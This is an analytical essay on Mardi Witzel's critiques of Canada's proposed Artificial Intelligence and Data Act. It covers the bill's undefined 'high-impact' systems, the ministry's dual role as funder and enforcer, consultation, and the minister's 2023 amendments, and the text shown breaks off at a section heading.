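# Mardi Witzel's critiques of Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act

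## The bill and its critic

The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) was a proposed Canadian federal law on artificial intelligence in the private sector. The government introduced it on 16 June 2022 as Part 3 of Bill C-27, the Digital Charter Implementation Act, 2022. The bill lapsed in January 2025, when prorogation formally ended the parliamentary session, so AIDA never became law. Mardi Witzel writes on AI governance for the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank in Waterloo, Ontario. She was writing about AIDA within three weeks of its introduction, and by August 2022 she was asking whether Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), the ministry in charge of the act, could impartially police an industry that it also funds.

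The bill that contained AIDA also contained two privacy measures, the Consumer Privacy Protection Act and an act to set up a data protection tribunal (Sookman, 2023). The law firm Fasken, in *The Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Canada and Abroad* (2022), calls AIDA the country's first attempt to regulate AI systems outside privacy law. In *Can We Trust AI*, Witzel (2022) was struck that the bill would bind private companies, at a time when many governments had AI strategies but few had binding rules.

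### What AIDA would have required

The drafters based AIDA on the federal government's power over interprovincial and international trade, so on paper it did not cover a system built and used within one province. The law firm BLG (2022) expected this limit to matter little, given how companies develop and use AI, and thought the government meant to cover nearly all AI. The 2022 text defined an AI system as technology that processes data about human activities, at least partly on its own, to generate content or to make decisions, recommendations or predictions.

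The act did not cover federal departments, Crown corporations, or systems used by the Department of National Defence and the two main intelligence agencies. In *AI Oversight, Accountability and Protecting Human Rights*, Tessono, Stevens and colleagues (2022) saw no legal or constitutional reason for these exclusions. They cited the unlawful use of Clearview AI's face recognition by the RCMP, the federal police force. A separate directive governed automated decisions in some federal bodies, but in their view it had many gaps and gave people no recourse.

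The law professor Teresa Scassa (2023), in *Regulating AI in Canada*, sorts AIDA's obligations by what they attach to: anonymized data, AI systems in general, and "high-impact" systems. A company that used or supplied anonymized data for AI would have needed measures governing how it anonymized the data and managed them afterwards. The remaining duties ran in sequence. Suppose a bank uses a model to predict which applicants will default on a loan:

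1. The bank assesses whether the model is a high-impact system. The criteria were to come later, in regulations, so in 2022 nobody could have completed this step.
2. If the answer is yes, the bank sets up measures to identify, assess and reduce the risks of harm and of biased output.
3. It monitors whether its staff follow those measures and whether the measures work.
4. It keeps records of the measures, and of its reasons for classing the model as it did.
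5. It publishes a plain-language description of how it uses the model, what the model predicts, and what it has done about the risks.
6. It notifies the minister if use of the model causes, or is likely to cause, material harm.

The firm that built the model and sold it to the bank would have had its own duties, including publishing a description of the model's intended use. Witzel counts seven requirements because she includes the one on anonymized data.

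The bill defined "harm" narrowly, as physical or psychological harm, property damage, or economic loss suffered by an individual. Critics quoted in The Logic's *Digital rights advocates say Ottawa's AI law still needs work* objected that this missed collective harms, which fall on a group or community. The bill separately defined "biased output" as output that disadvantages people without justification on a ground that Canadian human rights law prohibits, such as race. Tessono and colleagues doubted that this definition would resolve much. A lender can remove race from its model and still use postal codes, which often correlate closely with race. They also asked who would answer the moral question of whether a prediction is biased when it accurately reflects an unequal society.

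A company that breached these duties risked a fine of up to $10 million or 3 percent of its gross global revenue, whichever was greater. Witzel cites this maximum and calls the penalties severe. The percentage exceeds the fixed sum once revenue passes about $333 million, so it would have set the maximum for a large bank or technology company. The bill set higher penalties for three offences, which applied to any AI system, high-impact or not. The first was building or using a system with illegally obtained personal information. The second was making a system available while knowing it was likely to cause serious harm, or being reckless about that risk, if the harm then occurred. The third was making a system available with intent to defraud the public and cause substantial economic loss. A company faced a fine of up to $25 million or 5 percent of global revenue for these offences, and an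 individual faced prison.

If the minister had reasonable grounds to believe a company had breached the act, the minister could order it to audit itself or hire an independent auditor, at its own expense. The minister could also pick an official from within the ministry to serve as AI and Data Commissioner and handle day-to-day enforcement.

In April 2023, ten months after Bill C-27 was introduced, the House of Commons passed it at second reading, the vote on a bill's general principle. The bill then went to the Standing Committee on Industry and Technology (INDU) for detailed study. It was still there in 2024, when Witzel described its progress on the podcast Voices of Leadership.

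### Witzel's work and interests

Witzel told Voices of Leadership that she had held senior positions at the technology company NCR, left to raise her children, and served on boards. Around 2020 she went back to study board governance. A half-day course on AI governance caught her interest, and she read on her own for about eight months, beginning with the European Union's proposed AI Act, which a lawyer friend helped her understand. She asked Jim Balsillie, CIGI's founder, for advice, which led to an introduction to the institute, and she calls herself "a reasonably frequent writer" for it. She has never written code and describes her grasp of the technology as largely conceptual.

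In July 2022 Witzel was an associate at NuEnergy.ai, an Ottawa company that works on AI governance. She still held that position in August 2023, according to the author note in CIGI's *AI-Related Risk* (2023), a paper she wrote with the company's chief executive, Niraj Bhargava. By then she also sat on the board of PolyML, a machine-learning start-up, and by 2024 she was running it. She has advisory roles on an expert working group that helps Ontario's government set rules for its own use of AI and on an AI ethics panel of the Digital Governance Council, which works with private companies.

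NuEnergy.ai had a commercial stake in how Canada regulated AI. Its main product, the Machine Trust Platform, is software that measures AI systems on things such as privacy, transparency and bias. Soon after Bill C-27 was tabled, Communitech, a support organization for technology companies, reported that NuEnergy.ai had contracts with the RCMP, Public Services and Procurement Canada, and ISED itself, all under a federal program for trying out Canadian inventions. In the same article, Christian Siregar, a measurement expert at the company, said that organizations bound by AIDA would need governance frameworks and monitoring, and that the platform was "evolving" to help them comply.

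Witzel's business interest bears most directly on her July 2022 article, in which she predicted that laws like AIDA would create "an entire new services market" in AI assurance, meaning services that check whether a system deserves trust. She expected major growth within five years and wondered whether accountants, engineers, start-ups or some new profession would take on the work. The prediction is reasonable, since a duty to assess and monitor systems creates demand for people who can do so. It also implies that her own firm would prosper, which readers should take into account.

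The article does not discuss a further problem with AIDA, which would have let companies choose and pay their auditors. Tessono and colleagues cite evidence that this arrangement produces bad audits. In a two-year study of environmental auditing, auditors reported more accurately when their fees came from a common pool than when the audited firm paid them. AI audits might turn out better or worse than pollution audits, but Tessono and colleagues note that AI auditing has no professional code and no agreement on which discipline should oversee it. A large assurance market could therefore develop under such a law without giving the public much reason to trust the audited systems.

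Witzel raised her doubts about ISED while she was with a company that counted ISED as a client at around the same time. PolyML developed its first product, for robotic welding in car-parts plants, with a grant from a federally backed manufacturing program. Criticizing the ministry did not obviously benefit either business, so there is less reason to discount these doubts than her market forecast. PolyML does benefit from her emphasis on explainability, since it sells models whose workings people can inspect. She made this connection herself in an interview with Voices of Leadership, where she called explainability "foundational for trust".

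### Her CIGI writings and the case for disclosure

At least three of her CIGI publications deal with AIDA, in whole or in part. *Can We Trust AI* appeared on 6 July 2022, and "A Few Questions about Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act" followed on 11 August. The August date comes from the reference list of the report by Tessono and colleagues, in the edition published by The Dais (2023), a policy institute at Toronto Metropolitan University. The report cites the article as the source of its quotation from her on ISED. Her paper with Bhargava is dated August 2023. CIGI's publications carry a notice that the opinions are the authors' own and do not necessarily reflect those of the institute or its board.

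The July article is mostly description and forecast. Its only caution about AIDA is that it would take time to learn what companies had to do in practice, how they would demonstrate compliance, and how the government would approach enforcement. The 2023 paper discusses AIDA in a single paragraph, which notes without criticism that regulations would define "high impact". The paper focuses mainly on what companies should do about AI risk, whether or not a law compels them.

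Witzel and Bhargava build on ESG reporting, in which companies disclose environmental, social and governance matters that ordinary accounts leave out. Their CIGI paper adopts international accounting standards under which information is "material" if omitting or misstating it could reasonably be expected to influence investors' decisions. They argue that information about a company's AI often meets that test, because much of a modern company's value lies in intangible assets and AI is becoming one of the most valuable. They cite an estimate that intangibles rose from 17 percent of the market value of the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, in 1975 to 84 percent in 2015. That estimate covers all intangibles, including brands and patents, and does not show how much of the value comes from AI.

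They distinguish an ordinary decision model, which stays as its designers left it, from a machine-learning model, which depends on data that keep changing. A model trained on winter temperatures, for example, will predict badly in summer. They call this drift, regard it as normal, and conclude that a company cannot approve a system once and then stop monitoring it. They add that AI spreads its errors quickly and widely, and that it raises problems of fairness and explainability that older software seldom did. In 2023 they saw the main danger in poor management and oversight, more than in the powers of the technology, which is why they address boards.

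The authors cite Google as proof that such risks have financial consequences. In February 2023, its shares fell 9 percent in a day, a loss of about US$100 billion, after its chatbot Bard made a factual error in public. The authors concede that this is one isolated example. It shows that investors can react sharply to an AI failure, but not that they would have acted differently had Google disclosed more about how it governed its AI, which the case for disclosure also requires.

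The CIGI paper proposes that companies report on their enterprise-wide policies and their handling of each particular use of AI, with measurements of how well both are working. A developer might have to explain what data it chose for training and why, and a company using AI might have to explain how it monitors for drift. The paper examines an existing set of industry standards for software companies, which covers data privacy and security but not the trustworthiness of AI. It addresses its eight recommendations to the International Sustainability Standards Board, formed in 2021 to write a single global standard for such reporting. Companies would first state whether they develop, buy or host AI, and those with only low-risk uses would report less.

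The authors want companies to go further than the law asks because "regulation and standards never entirely keep up with innovation". They also say the regulatory approaches available at the time had led to little practical implementation, which they call a fundamental weakness. This criticism covers AIDA and the European and American proposals, though all three were still drafts in 2023 and could hardly have changed much inside companies yet.

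Disclosure of this kind would have protected investors rather than the people AIDA had in view. The paper mentions a manufacturer that uses AI to screen résumés. If the system wrongly rejects an applicant, the applicant may suffer an economic loss, which AIDA counts as harm, while the company's investors lose nothing and may never hear of it. Witzel and Bhargava acknowledge that other disclosures matter to other people, but defend their focus on financial materiality as a starting point that fits the new board's direction. They also expect such harms to affect a company's value eventually. That seems right for harms that lead to a scandal or a lawsuit, but much less certain when a rejected applicant never learns that a machine made the decision.

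## Her objections to the 2022 text

Witzel raised two points about the 2022 text that other critics took much further. In August 2022 she asked how ISED could enforce the act impartially. In her 2023 paper with Bhargava, she noted, without criticizing it, that AIDA left its central term, "high-impact system", to be defined later. Lawyers, an opposition MP and some of the companies AIDA would have covered objected to the missing definition.

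### A definition without criteria

The bill defined a high-impact system as an AI system that "meets the criteria for a high-impact system that are established in regulations", but no such regulations existed. Elizabeth May, the leader of the Green Party, quoted the phrase in the House of Commons on 7 March 2023 and complained of "tautology", according to openparliament.ca. The definition was not strictly circular, because regulations would eventually have given it content, but until then it had none. Witzel and Bhargava wrote in their CIGI paper that the term was "to be fully defined in the regulations", which was a little generous, because the bill did not even partly define it.

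The gap mattered more because AIDA asked companies to classify their own systems, and most of their duties depended on the classification. AIDA left both the criteria and the method for applying them to future regulations, as Scassa points out, so companies had neither in 2022.

However, no company would have faced penalties on this basis. ISED set out its plans in March 2023 in the Government of Canada's *Canada Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (Companion document)*, which had no legal force. The plans allowed six months to consult on the regulations, twelve to draft them, three to consult again and three more before the regulations took effect. AIDA would have come into force no sooner than 2025.

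The blank definition caused trouble before that, both for MPs, who had to vote on a law without knowing which systems it covered, and for companies trying to plan. Hemmadi's *Businesses warn Ottawa's proposal for AI rules are too vague* reported that the lack of detail had "spooked" some leading Canadian AI start-ups and some large firms that use AI. The businesses feared a stifling law. CIPPIC, a technology-law clinic at the University of Ottawa, wanted a stronger one but objected to the same gap, and its *Planned Obsolescence* called for a definition in the act itself.

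Witzel and Bhargava describe two more structured schemes, though they do not use either to criticize AIDA. One, the European Union's 2021 proposal, sorted AI into unacceptable, high, limited and minimal risk. Most of its requirements applied to high-risk systems, so that developers of less risky ones could work more freely. It also banned some uses, whereas AIDA, as Scassa notes, prohibited no technology. AIDA separated only high-impact systems from the rest, and did not specify which systems were high-impact.

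The other scheme was Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that federal bodies have to use for their automated decisions. Its questions include how far humans are involved, whether the decision can be reversed and how long its effects last. The answers put the system on one of four levels, from little or no impact to very high impact. Each level has its own requirements for matters such as peer review, notice, explanation and human involvement. According to Scassa, the directive behind the questionnaire also covers effects on communities and ecosystems, which AIDA's definition of harm left out.

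Canadian officials therefore had working criteria for judging the impact of an automated decision before they drafted AIDA, and could have put a version of them in the bill. The questionnaire would not have suited every private use of AI. A system that ranks videos, for instance, makes no single decision that an official could reverse. Officials would have had to adapt the criteria with care, but that hardly justified leaving criteria out of the bill.

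### Three cases from her interview

In her 2024 interview with Voices of Leadership, Witzel mentioned three uses of AI that make a fair test of the definition: recommending shows on Netflix, predicting whether a borrower will default, and finding out why welding robots throw off sparks. She used the Netflix and loan examples to explain why explainability matters more for some models than for others, and the welding example to show what AI can do for a manufacturer. She did not apply AIDA to any of them.

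Under the 2022 text alone, nobody could have classified any of the three. The companion document allows a guess, because in it the Government of Canada listed seven factors that it expected to consider:

- evidence of a risk to health, safety or human rights;
- how severe the harm could be;
- the scale of use;
- harms that have already occurred;
- how far people can, in practice, opt out;
- economic or social imbalances, and the age of the people affected;
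- how well another law already covers the risk.

The loan model is the easiest case. The government named credit screening as a use of interest because it could lead to discrimination and economic harm. A person who needs a loan can seldom opt out of the lender's system and has much less power than the bank. The last factor, existing regulation, weighs the other way, because the Bank Act already applied to banks and the federal banking supervisor was updating its guidelines on models to account for AI. The government did not say how it would weigh the factors, so a bank could have argued in good faith that existing supervision was enough.

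Witzel thought it did not much matter how Netflix arrived at a recommendation, since "it's not a high stakes decision". The government, though, included online content recommendation among the systems of interest, saying it could influence behaviour and emotion on a large scale and might harm people's health. It may have had social media feeds in mind more than film catalogues, but its description fits both. Witzel was judging the stakes of a single recommendation, while the government was considering the combined effect of many. Either approach is defensible, but a streaming company could not have learned from the bill which one to use.

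The welding model is PolyML's. Sensors on the equipment record variables such as pressure, current, resistance and sound. The model identifies, from a very large data set, the two or three variables that contribute most to the sparks, which damage parts and wear down the equipment. The manufacturer then adjusts its process.

PolyML's model might have fallen outside AIDA, because the act covered only systems that process data about human activities. Tessono and colleagues read that wording as excluding data about non-human activities. Even if the model did count as an AI system under the act, it differs from the government's examples of safety systems that rely on sensors. Those were self-driving vehicles and medical triage, where an error can injure someone directly. PolyML's model informs a decision about machine settings, and vehicle safety already has its own statute. A model that decided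 alone which welds were sound enough for a car would be a harder case.

Witzel calls PolyML's technology "horizontal", meaning the same method could also be used to study bank fraud, creditworthiness or the genetics of rare diseases. A sensible definition would therefore have to depend on what a system is used for, and the company might need a different answer for each customer. Such a definition is difficult to write into a statute, which supports the government's case for leaving the detail until later.

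### Would regulations have been more agile?

The Government of Canada said that putting the criteria in regulations would let it identify the relevant systems precisely, keep the rules compatible with foreign ones such as the EU's, and update them as the technology advanced. Cabinet can change a regulation without a new vote in Parliament.

The release of ChatGPT in November 2022, five months after the government introduced AIDA, gave this argument some force. A fixed list written that June might well have overlooked general-purpose chatbots. In the CIGI paper, Witzel and Bhargava themselves say that the rise of generative AI made it clear that laws of this kind would have to evolve. But by the government's own schedule, the first set of regulations would have taken two years, so only later changes would have been faster.

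Scassa disputes the government's description of this approach as "agile" in the bill's preamble. The term comes from software development, where it describes teams that work in short cycles and adjust to what they learn. She argues that agile regulation means a regulator experiments, measures the results and adapts. One common tool is the regulatory sandbox, in which companies try out new products under a regulator's supervision. She draws on a World Economic Forum report that favours guidance, standards and codes of practice but also says a more rigid legal framework need not prevent agility. AIDA created no separate regulator to do any of this, and in her view it simply moved the job of setting legal norms from Parliament to the executive.

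Regulations, rather than the bill itself, would have settled what counted as material harm, who was qualified to audit a system, and which breaches were minor or very serious. They would also have supplied nearly the whole scheme of administrative penalties, which are fines imposed without a prosecution. Scassa calls the bill "almost a regulatory blank cheque" and warns that parts of such a law may never take effect. Her example is Canada's 2010 anti-spam law, whose provision allowing private lawsuits, by her account, still lacked the necessary regulations twelve years later.

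The government promised to develop and evaluate the regulations with stakeholders "on a regular cycle", which would have met part of Scassa's test, but nothing in her account of the bill suggests that AIDA required it to. Her argument against leaving almost everything to regulations is persuasive, but it does not follow that the act had to name every high-impact system. Parliament could have written the seven factors into the statute and let cabinet apply them to particular uses. MPs would then have known what they were voting for, and the list of high-impact systems could still have changed with the technology. By late 2023 the government had moved some way in this direction. Deeth Williams Wall's *Proposed Amendments to Part 3 of Bill C-27* (2023), a law firm's marked-up copy of the text, shows the reference to regulations replaced by classes of use in a schedule.

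### Could ISED enforce the act impartially?

Witzel's best-known sentence on AIDA is the one that Tessono and colleagues quote. She asked how ISED, which works with companies that use digital technology and AI and helps to fund them, could be "an impartial enforcer" of rules on what "its constituent clients" do with that technology. Scassa cites the same August 2022 article where she raises the ministry's lack of independence. The argument has two stated premises and one that the question takes for granted:

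1. ISED funds and works with companies that make or use AI.
2. AIDA would put ISED in charge of enforcing the rules on those companies.
3. A ministry with such ties may not police the companies impartially.

The Government of Canada says it had allocated $568 million under its national AI strategy for research, talent, and the development and adoption of standards. Scassa quotes the prime minister's 2021 instructions to the minister to support AI innovation and research. Witzel's own company had a federal grant, and she told Voices of Leadership that Canadian start-ups are "particularly reliant on federal funding" because the country's venture capital investors are conservative.

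The word "clients" suits these start-ups better than some others AIDA would have covered, such as a large bank or an American technology company, which might owe ISED nothing. The slightly different worry with those companies is that a minister who wants Canadians to adopt AI may be reluctant to restrict it, whoever sells it.

AIDA did put the minister in charge of enforcement, with some qualifications. The AI and Data Commissioner would have had no security of tenure and only the powers the minister chose to delegate. Cabinet, not the minister alone, would have set the criteria for high-impact systems. The Government of Canada stressed that the minister could only refer cases for prosecution, and that the Public Prosecution Service would decide independently whether to prosecute. Police would have investigated the most serious offences. The minister would still have held most of the everyday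 powers, including those to demand records, order an audit or make a company stop using a dangerous system.

It is harder to show that such ties lead to biased enforcement. Other ministries also regulate industries they want to see develop. Scassa mentions that Health Canada was setting up a regulatory sandbox for advanced therapies and Transport Canada was working out how to regulate automated vehicles. If combining these roles were enough to disqualify a ministry, much of Canadian regulation would be suspect.

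The government also argued for combining policy and enforcement because AI regulation was new. Each enforcement decision would affect policy, it said, so the two functions had to work closely together in the early years. It expected the commissioner's statutory role to separate enforcement from ISED's other activities. ISED also had a reason to enforce the act well, because it wanted people to use AI and a scandal could damage their trust. In a survey that the government cited, 71 percent of respondents believed that AI could be trusted if public authorities regulated it.

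These are fair points, but AIDA offered few safeguards if they proved wrong. According to Scassa, it gave individuals no way to file a complaint or have one investigated. The minister could appoint an advisory committee and decide whether to publish its advice. Under these rules, a biased enforcer would mostly have failed to act, and outsiders would have struggled to detect or challenge that. The government's plan to begin with education and voluntary compliance was sensible enough for a new law, but it would have made this even harder, because favouritism towards an industry can look like patience for several years.

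Witzel's doubt is therefore justified as a criticism of the design. She does not claim that ISED would have favoured anyone, and her doubt is not evidence that it would have. AIDA never came into force, so there is no enforcement record to examine.

### The independent bodies her readers proposed

Tessono and colleagues use Witzel's sentence in their discussion of public consultation. If some departments channel money to innovators, they ask, which departments can the public turn to when an innovation may do harm? They make their own case about oversight later, comparing the AI and Data Commissioner with the Commissioner of Competition, whom cabinet appoints and who leads an independent law enforcement agency. They suggest three ways to give AIDA an independent enforcer.

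The first would turn the Privacy Commissioner from an ombudsperson into a regulator able to open inquiries and check compliance. Tessono and colleagues compare this role to that of the Canadian Food Inspection Agency, which investigates salmonella outbreaks and coordinates recalls. The commissioner's office already existed and had been asking for stronger powers for years. But it deals with personal information, and some of the dangers the government had in mind, such as a faulty self-driving car, have little to do with privacy.

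Another option was a new tribunal that would set standards for audits and withdraw or recall systems that broke the law. Parliament could also have extended the data protection tribunal already proposed in Bill C-27, which would have avoided duplication because privacy and AI overlap so much. But that tribunal was mainly meant to hear appeals from the Privacy Commissioner's decisions. If the same body investigated companies and then judged them, it would have a different impartiality problem from ISED's.

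The European AI board they cite is not an obvious model of separation, because it would have included the European Commission, which wrote the EU proposal. The American bill they cite is more useful because it dealt with capacity. It would have created a technology bureau inside the Federal Trade Commission, an independent agency, with at least 50 new staff within two years, and added 25 people to the agency's consumer protection enforcement. Independence would have achieved little in Canada without comparable resources. Tessono and colleagues make a related complaint about AIDA's advisory committee, which would have had no investigators or budget.

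Others shared the underlying concern. CIPPIC also asked for an independent regulator, citing Tessono and colleagues. After the bill lapsed, *Missed opportunities in AI regulation* (2025) still listed the "dual agendas of regulating and promoting AI and data" among the problems that future Canadian law should acknowledge.

### The complaint about consultation

In 2024 Witzel told Voices of Leadership that there was "quite a hue and cry" over whether the government had consulted the public enough about AIDA. She did not say who was right, commenting only that regulators have to be careful with new technology and need to educate people as well as consult them. Later in the interview, though, she mentioned that the EU's proposal followed three years of extensive consultation.

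The complaint about consultation had a solid basis. Tessono and colleagues knew of one consultation before the bill appeared, with the government's own AI advisory council, and found no public record of what the council had said. ISED had recent experience running consultations, having held them on a quantum strategy and on bankruptcy rules. Scassa contrasted AIDA with Canada's existing privacy law for businesses, which Parliament built on a code that many interested parties had negotiated. Scassa recommended scrapping AIDA and starting again with a proper consultation. An article in The Conversation, *The federal government's proposed AI legislation misses the mark on protecting Canadians*, called the government's consultations on AI "largely theatrical".

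The Logic reported that the minister, François-Philippe Champagne, answered that the government had held more than 300 meetings since introducing the bill. Those meetings could influence amendments, but they came too late to shape the original text, including its choice of ISED as enforcer. The government also promised a broad consultation on the regulations once the bill had passed. Tessono and colleagues found little reassurance in the prospect of later consultation, because the minister would decide whom to consult. Groups that had no say in the 2022 text would have depended on the same ministry to include them in defining "high-impact".

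## The minister's amendments of 2023

The minister, François-Philippe Champagne, told INDU on 26 September 2023 that the government would consider changes to AIDA, but he did not provide any wording. Two days later, opposition members halted a hearing just after the Privacy Commissioner's opening remarks and passed a motion demanding the drafts, according to Tech Newsday's *Champagne squeezed to produce proposed amendments on privacy, AI bills* (2023). Champagne outlined the changes in a letter of 3 October and sent the full text on 28 November, with a guide to the ministry's reasons.

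The lawyer Barry Sookman testified that same day without having seen the text. His complaints included that AIDA did not define high-risk AI, according to Tech Newsday's *Proposed Canadian AI law ‘fundamentally flawed,’ Parliament told* (2023). Sookman pointed out in *Analyzing AIDA 2.0* (2023) that INDU was by then halfway through its hearings on Bill C-27. Many witnesses had therefore commented on a version that the government now wanted to replace. The committee had still not formally adopted the amendments in late 2024, when JD Supra's *AI Watch Global Regulatory Tracker* described them as substantial.

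### Seven classes of use

Under the new definition, a system would be high-impact if at least one of its intended uses "may reasonably be concluded" to fall within a class in a schedule to the act. The ISED text listed seven classes:

1. decisions about employment, including hiring, pay, promotion, training and dismissal;
2. decisions about whether to provide services to an individual, of what type, at what cost and in what order of priority;
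3. the use of biometric information to identify people, except to authenticate them with their consent, or to assess their behaviour or state of mind;
4. the moderation or ranking of content on online communications platforms, including search engines and social media;
5. health care and emergency services, except for medical devices, which Health Canada already regulates;
6. decisions by courts and administrative bodies about individuals in proceedings before them;
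7. help for police and other peace officers in their law enforcement work.

Whether a system is high-impact depends on what it is used for. A language model could be high-impact when it ranks job applicants but not when it drafts advertisements. One committee witness, quoted by openparliament.ca, preferred the phrase "a system used in a high-impact context". This approach suits technology like PolyML's, which can serve very different customers.

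The last two classes also narrowed a gap that Tessono and colleagues had criticized. AIDA still would not have bound the RCMP, but a company selling face recognition to the police would have had to meet its requirements. But the list had no class for self-driving vehicles, which ISED had named in the companion document.

Cabinet could add, change or delete a class by regulation. It would first have to consider four factors: the risk of adverse effects on individuals and society, how severe and extensive those effects were, the social and economic circumstances of the people affected, and whether another law adequately regulated the use. Sookman called the factors a significant improvement. He also noted that cabinet only had to consider them, so it could still list a use that another regulator handled well, and that they did not apply to the seven initial classes.

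His larger objection was that a system could be high-impact without posing any particular risk of harm. Cohere, a Canadian company that builds language models, made the same complaint to the committee about the employment class. ISED replied in the guide that a low-risk use would need little effort to reduce its risks. This only partly answered the objection, because an employer using AI to choose who attends a training course would still have had to keep records, publish a description of the system and maintain a written accountability framework, even if the choice was harmless. A minimum level of risk in the definition would have spared the employer most of this work, but it would also have given companies a reason to argue that their systems fell below the minimum.

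### The three cases again

The bank's loan model falls within class 2 because the bank uses it to decide whether an individual gets a service and at what cost. Involving a human loan officer would not change this, since the class covers any use "in matters relating to" the decision. The bank can also no longer argue that existing supervision is enough, because other regulation matters only when cabinet changes the list. A model that scores only companies would probably fall outside the class, which refers to services for individuals.

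A streaming company could have reasonably argued that class 4 did not cover its film recommendations, but it could not have been certain. Netflix ranks content, but it is not obviously an "online communications platform", a term that the amendments did not define. The schedule's examples are search engines and social media, and the harms that ISED described in its guide, such as moderation systems confusing people who recount violence with people who promote it, mostly arise where users post material. Sookman nonetheless read the class as covering any digital service that curates content. An official's statement on openparliament.ca also described the schedule broadly, as including systems that can influence behaviour through online recommendations.

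PolyML's welding model would not have been high-impact, because none of the seven classes covers the adjustment of factory equipment. The amendments did remove any doubt about whether the model would count as AI even though its data describe machines. They redefined an AI system as one that uses a model to make inferences and generate output, whatever kind of data it processes.

It is harder to say how the amendments would have classified PolyML's underlying technology, because they created a separate category for general-purpose systems. These were AI systems designed for use, or to be adapted for use, in many fields and for many purposes, including ones their developers had not foreseen. Witzel presents the method as suited to many industries, so its classification would have depended on what PolyML sold. If the company sold only finished models, each for one task, it could say that none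 of them was general-purpose. A tool that customers adapted for themselves would fit the definition rather well, and PolyML, a start-up with a product for car-parts plants, might then have had some of the same duties as OpenAI.

### Who would have had to do what

The 2022 text put most duties on whoever was "responsible" for a system, and developers worried that they would have to answer for what their customers did. The amendments divided the duties by role. If one firm trained a model to predict loan defaults, a second built it into lending software, and a bank ran the software, each would have its own duties.

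The first firm would have to set up measures to govern its training data and reduce the risk of biased output. It would also prepare a model card, a document describing the model, and give it to the software company. The software company would then assess the harm that could result from intended and foreseeable uses, take measures against it, and test those measures. It would include features that let people oversee the system, make sure the system worked reliably even in unusual conditions, and write a manual for the bank. If the model's developer had not met the standards, the software company would have to correct the shortfall before release.

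The bank's duties would continue while it ran the system. It would have to manage and test for risks, have people oversee the system, let users comment on its performance and publish a plain-language description. If it had reasonable grounds to suspect serious harm, it would have to investigate. If it confirmed the harm, it would have to stop the system until it had fixed the problem, and report to the commissioner. It would have to do the same if its safeguards against serious harm did not work. ISED gave death and bodily injury as examples of such harm. A biased loan model might never reach that threshold, however many people it wrongly refused, so the strongest of these duties could rarely have applied to lending.

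Companies would have had these duties only once they put a system or model on the market or into use, not during research. Sookman still feared that the rules for models would burden whole communities of researchers and open-source developers. This fear seems somewhat overstated, because those rules would have covered only models supplied for use in a high-impact system. A student who posted a model online might have had a good deal to do if it was for screening résumés, but probably nothing if it was an experimental image model.

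### General-purpose systems

The October letter had already treated systems such as ChatGPT as a group needing its own rules, according to Bennett Jones' *Minister of Innovation Science and Industry of Canada Releases Proposed Amendments*. The November text gave suppliers of these systems many of the same duties as suppliers of high-impact systems, plus two notable others.

The supplier would have to make its "best efforts" to ensure the public could recognize text, images, audio or video as AI-generated, either unaided or with free software. ISED chose this standard because watermarking, which embeds a detectable signal in the output, was still unreliable. The supplier would also need a qualified third party to assess its compliance before release. The amendments set no such requirement for high-impact systems, so a chatbot that helps people write letters would need an outside assessment,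 but software that helps police identify suspects would not unless it was also general-purpose. In its guide, ISED did not explain this difference, which is hard to justify by risk.

Operators of general-purpose systems would have to keep watching for harms as people found new uses. If someone might reasonably mistake an AI system of any class for a person, its operator would have to make sure that it promptly identified itself as AI.

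Sookman compared the amendments with the political agreement that the European Union reached in December 2023. The EU reserved its heaviest duties for models with systemic risks, which it initially identified as those trained using more than 10^25 computing operations. Other general-purpose models had lighter duties, and open-source ones were exempt from most of these. The Canadian text set no such threshold. Cabinet could have made different rules for different categories of system, but the act itself would have imposed the full list of duties on all of them.

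The November text treated general-purpose and "high-risk" systems as separate categories, although a system could belong to both. Mondaq's *The Demise of the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA)* later went too far in complaining that AIDA automatically deemed general-purpose products "high-risk", though the complaint is fair about the weight of the duties.

### The commissioner and Witzel's objections

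Witzel seems not to have published an assessment of the amendments, and she did not mention them in her 2024 interview with Voices of Leadership. Comparing them with her earlier objections therefore requires inference, and she might not agree with the result.

Her main question was whether ISED could enforce rules impartially on companies that it funds. In the guide, ISED acknowledged that some stakeholders saw a conflict between enforcement and the ministry's economic priorities. Its answer was to write the AI and Data Commissioner's powers into the act instead of leaving the minister to delegate them. The commissioner could:

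- demand a company's accountability framework and recommend corrections;
- ask how a company had classified its system, and tell it in writing, with reasons, whether the commissioner agreed;
- carry out an audit where there were reasonable grounds to suspect a breach, which included entering business premises, copying data and testing systems;
- exchange information with other regulators, such as the Privacy Commissioner and the banking supervisor.

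The commissioner would also publish an annual report on enforcement. If the minister asked for an audit without reasonable grounds, the commissioner would have to refuse and explain why in writing. This would have given companies some protection against politically motivated audits.

Witzel worries mostly that the ministry would be too gentle with its clients, and the amendments did much less to address this. The commissioner would still have worked inside ISED and could have delegated audits to the department's staff. Only the minister could have ordered a company to fix a breach or withdraw a system, so the commissioner might have found a serious problem and the minister might have done nothing about it. Under a less conspicuous clause, the minister would have exercised all the commissioner's powers if nobody held the post, so a minister who disliked the division of powers could have undone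 it by not appointing anyone.

The Dais' *Submission on the Proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act* (2023), which followed a roundtable with more than 30 participants, also objected to the plans because a commissioner appointed by ISED's minister would lack independence. Civil society recommendations published by OpenMedia in March 2024 repeated the Assembly of First Nations' concern about the commissioner's independence. The amendments would have made biased enforcement easier to notice, mainly through the annual report, but they left in place the conflict of interest that Witzel had identified.

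The amendments went further in defining a high-impact system, since MPs and companies could now read which uses the act covered. Witzel had cautioned in July 2022 that it would take time to learn what companies had to do in practice. That was still true, because most of the new duties were to be met "in accordance with the regulations", which nobody had written. Sookman objected that the text did not even include general principles to guide the regulations.

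Explainability matters a great deal to Witzel, but the amendments hardly address it. She told Voices of Leadership that people want to know how a model reaches its output when it affects their fundamental rights, finances or health care. The schedule covers much the same areas, but the text did not require high-impact systems to be explainable. A bank could have published an accurate description of its loan model and had people oversee it, yet still been unable to tell an applicant why the model gave her a bad score. Regulations might have added a requirement for explainability.

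In the same interview, Witzel worried that the overhead of AI governance would widen the gap between large and small companies. The amendments would have partly addressed this by letting a company fit its accountability framework to its size and risks, and by requiring the commissioner to consider the size of businesses in enforcement. But a small supplier of a general-purpose system would still have needed the same third-party assessment as a large one.

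### Sookman, Artyushina and the cost of delay

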